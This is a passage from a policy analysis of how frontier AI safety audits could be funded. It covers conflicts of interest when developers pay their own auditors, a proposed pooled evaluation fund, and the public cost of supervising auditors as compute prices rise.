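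In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The Commerce Department would license the assessors, and CAISI would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. A separate discussion draft from June 2026 would have CAISI do most of the licensing. Kalkar and colleagues mention no funding for these tasks in either text. Even if the final bill authorized funding, CAISI would have to wait for an appropriation or do the extra work with the staff it has.

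According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and cannot provide public money, so any official supervision of the auditors would have to be paid for from an existing budget.

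### When the audited company is the customer

Kalkar and colleagues compare AI evaluation today with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another. Investors trusted the grades, even on securities backed by risky mortgages, and lost money when the housing market collapsed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about financial auditing before the crisis. Auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may favour those companies without realising it.

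The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB, let companies keep paying their own auditors but barred the auditors from selling them certain other services. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for AI, so that an evaluator cannot also sell a developer advice on fixing what it found. Such a ban could affect Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic. If Anthropic also chose Accenture as its Illinois auditor, the attorney general would have to decide whether that group counts as a financial interest.

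Illinois bans making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result, which prevents the most obvious abuse, but the developer still decides whom to hire next year. Auditors also have few potential clients. An auditor with six equal clients would lose a sixth of its income if one left over a harsh report, and the other five might leave too after reading it. A large accounting firm can more easily afford to lose a client.

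Competition on price could also bring back the problem that private audits are meant to solve. An auditor who agrees to a fixed fee for several years is in the same position as a public body with a flat budget. If testing costs rose, the auditor could do less testing and still deliver a signed report.

A law can prevent this by setting a minimum amount of testing. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI evaluation has few such standards. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the institutions needed to certify evaluators and validate their methods do not exist yet. Until they do, a developer can satisfy the law with a cheap audit, and an auditor who insists on more testing may lose the contract.

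### Other ways to pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers could pay for audits, or a regulator could pay from a pool it administers. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes or regulated sectors could contribute, as could the whole industry through a levy. Governments could also combine these methods. They focus particularly on insurers and regulators because both have more reason than a developer to want an accurate result. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these options work, and they recommend more research instead of choosing one.

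That caution seems justified, especially for insurers. An insurer loses money only up to the limit of its policy, while the catastrophes covered by the Illinois law involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. An insurer might therefore pay for good audits of common failures but much weaker audits of the worst dangers. Some insurers have also sought permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that does not cover a risk has little reason to pay someone to measure it.

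Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards.

### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that would keep developers paying but take away their choice of evaluator. It would work like this:

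1. A law obliges developers to pay in advance. Fees depend on the expected work, including the number of model families, how much the models have changed and how complex the assessment is.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. It belongs to the body that licenses evaluators but has separate governors, and neither developers nor evaluators have a say in running it. A publicly accountable authority approves its budget and fees.
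3. The administrator divides the money into five accounts. The first pays for assessments, and the second is a reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. The others cover new methods and training, public reporting, and administration.
4. Licensed evaluators bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. The administrator first rules out plans that are technically inadequate and only then compares costs, while an independent committee oversees the assignments. A developer can object that the chosen evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks the right expertise, but it cannot pick a replacement.
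5. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator delivers its evidence and its final report. The findings do not affect the payment, and the administrator does not need to see them.
6. The licensing body re-checks some assessments. It chooses some at random and others because the stakes are high or someone has made a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions lack support must do more work at its own expense and may lose its licence.

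This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, and fees based on workload would adjust to rising costs better than a flat levy. This arrangement also differs from voluntary funding, such as Meta's funding of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to run the board for six years, but the board relies on Meta to add more.

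A compulsory fund could still lose capacity if the authority that approves its budget wanted to keep fees down, as the SEC did with the PCAOB. If officials kept the AI fund's budget fixed while evaluators' bids rose, the administrator would have to buy fewer assessments or less thorough ones.

Kalkar and colleagues also want the fund to cover organisations that use AI, such as an employer screening job applicants or a school with an AI tutor, and to have them eventually pay into it. More payers would make the fund's income steadier, but assessing every high-risk use of AI could leave evaluators less time for the most dangerous models. Separate minimum budgets for the two kinds of work would help prevent this.

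### What the public still has to pay for

Even if developers pay for all the audits, someone has to decide who is qualified to do them. California's estimate suggests that this alone could cost several million dollars a year. Vetting auditors is mostly office work, so its cost should grow roughly in line with salaries and the number of auditors.

Re-checking audits is more exposed to rising costs because repeating a test takes as much computing as running the original. Suppose private audits cost $50 million a year, and the public supervisor has a flat annual budget of $5 million to repeat a tenth of the work. Using the cost growth from the worked example, the table compares this arrangement with a public body that does all the testing itself on a flat $50 million a year.

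| Compute cost for the same programme | Testing a flat $50m public budget covers after three years | Private audit work a flat $5m can re-check |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 92% | 9.2% |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 59% | 5.9% |
| Triples every year | 13% | 1.3% |

The supervisor's capacity falls by the same proportion as the public tester's, but restoring it costs a tenth as much. With 1.5-fold growth, the supervisor would need an extra $3.4 million by the third year, and the public tester would need $34 million. Private auditors would still do all the original testing if their fees kept up with costs.

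Reading an auditor's records would cost supervisors less than repeating its tests. The records would show whether the auditor had used too few runs or set the token limit too low, but not always whether a better scaffold would have revealed a dangerous skill. Supervisors would also need the full records, which Illinois does not give its officials.

The auditor who approved a developer's controls should not investigate why they failed. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, so the state needs staff who can understand the report and act on it quickly. Investigations can also be expensive. METR used about $400,000 of free credits on its limited inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A pooled fund could cover these costs from its reserve, but the Illinois law, as the two firms describe it, does not provide for one.

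Some tests for nuclear, chemical or biological dangers depend on classified knowledge. Private companies with cleared staff can help run them, and developers could reimburse the cost. The government still has to write the most sensitive questions and decide who may see the answers, so it needs its own experts.

Private audits could also make those experts harder to keep. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialised non-profits and government institutes. If a law required audits, private auditors would use developers' money to compete for the same people. CAISI's ordinary pay bands stop at $197,200, and private auditors can offer more, so the supervisor might lose its best staff to the firms it supervises.

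### Whether audits stop the erosion

Private audits can prevent much of the erosion in routine testing if a law sets a minimum standard and audit fees rise with costs. They also shift some of the erosion to the supervisor's checks, where it is harder to see. In the middle row of the table, developers still publish an audit every year, but the supervisor repeats about one-seventeenth of the work instead of one-tenth. A bad audit is then more likely to go unnoticed, and auditors who know this have less reason to be careful.

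A legislature could avoid this by adding a charge to every audit bill. With a 10% charge, the supervisor in the example would begin with $5 million and receive $8.4 million in the third year if compute costs grew 1.5-fold a year, enough to keep re-checking a tenth of the work. The main drawback is that cheap audits would bring in less money, even though the supervisor would have more reason to worry about their quality. A minimum payment from each developer would protect against that. Illinois already charges developers for administering its law, so it has a way to collect the money. It would first have to give someone the job of checking the auditors.
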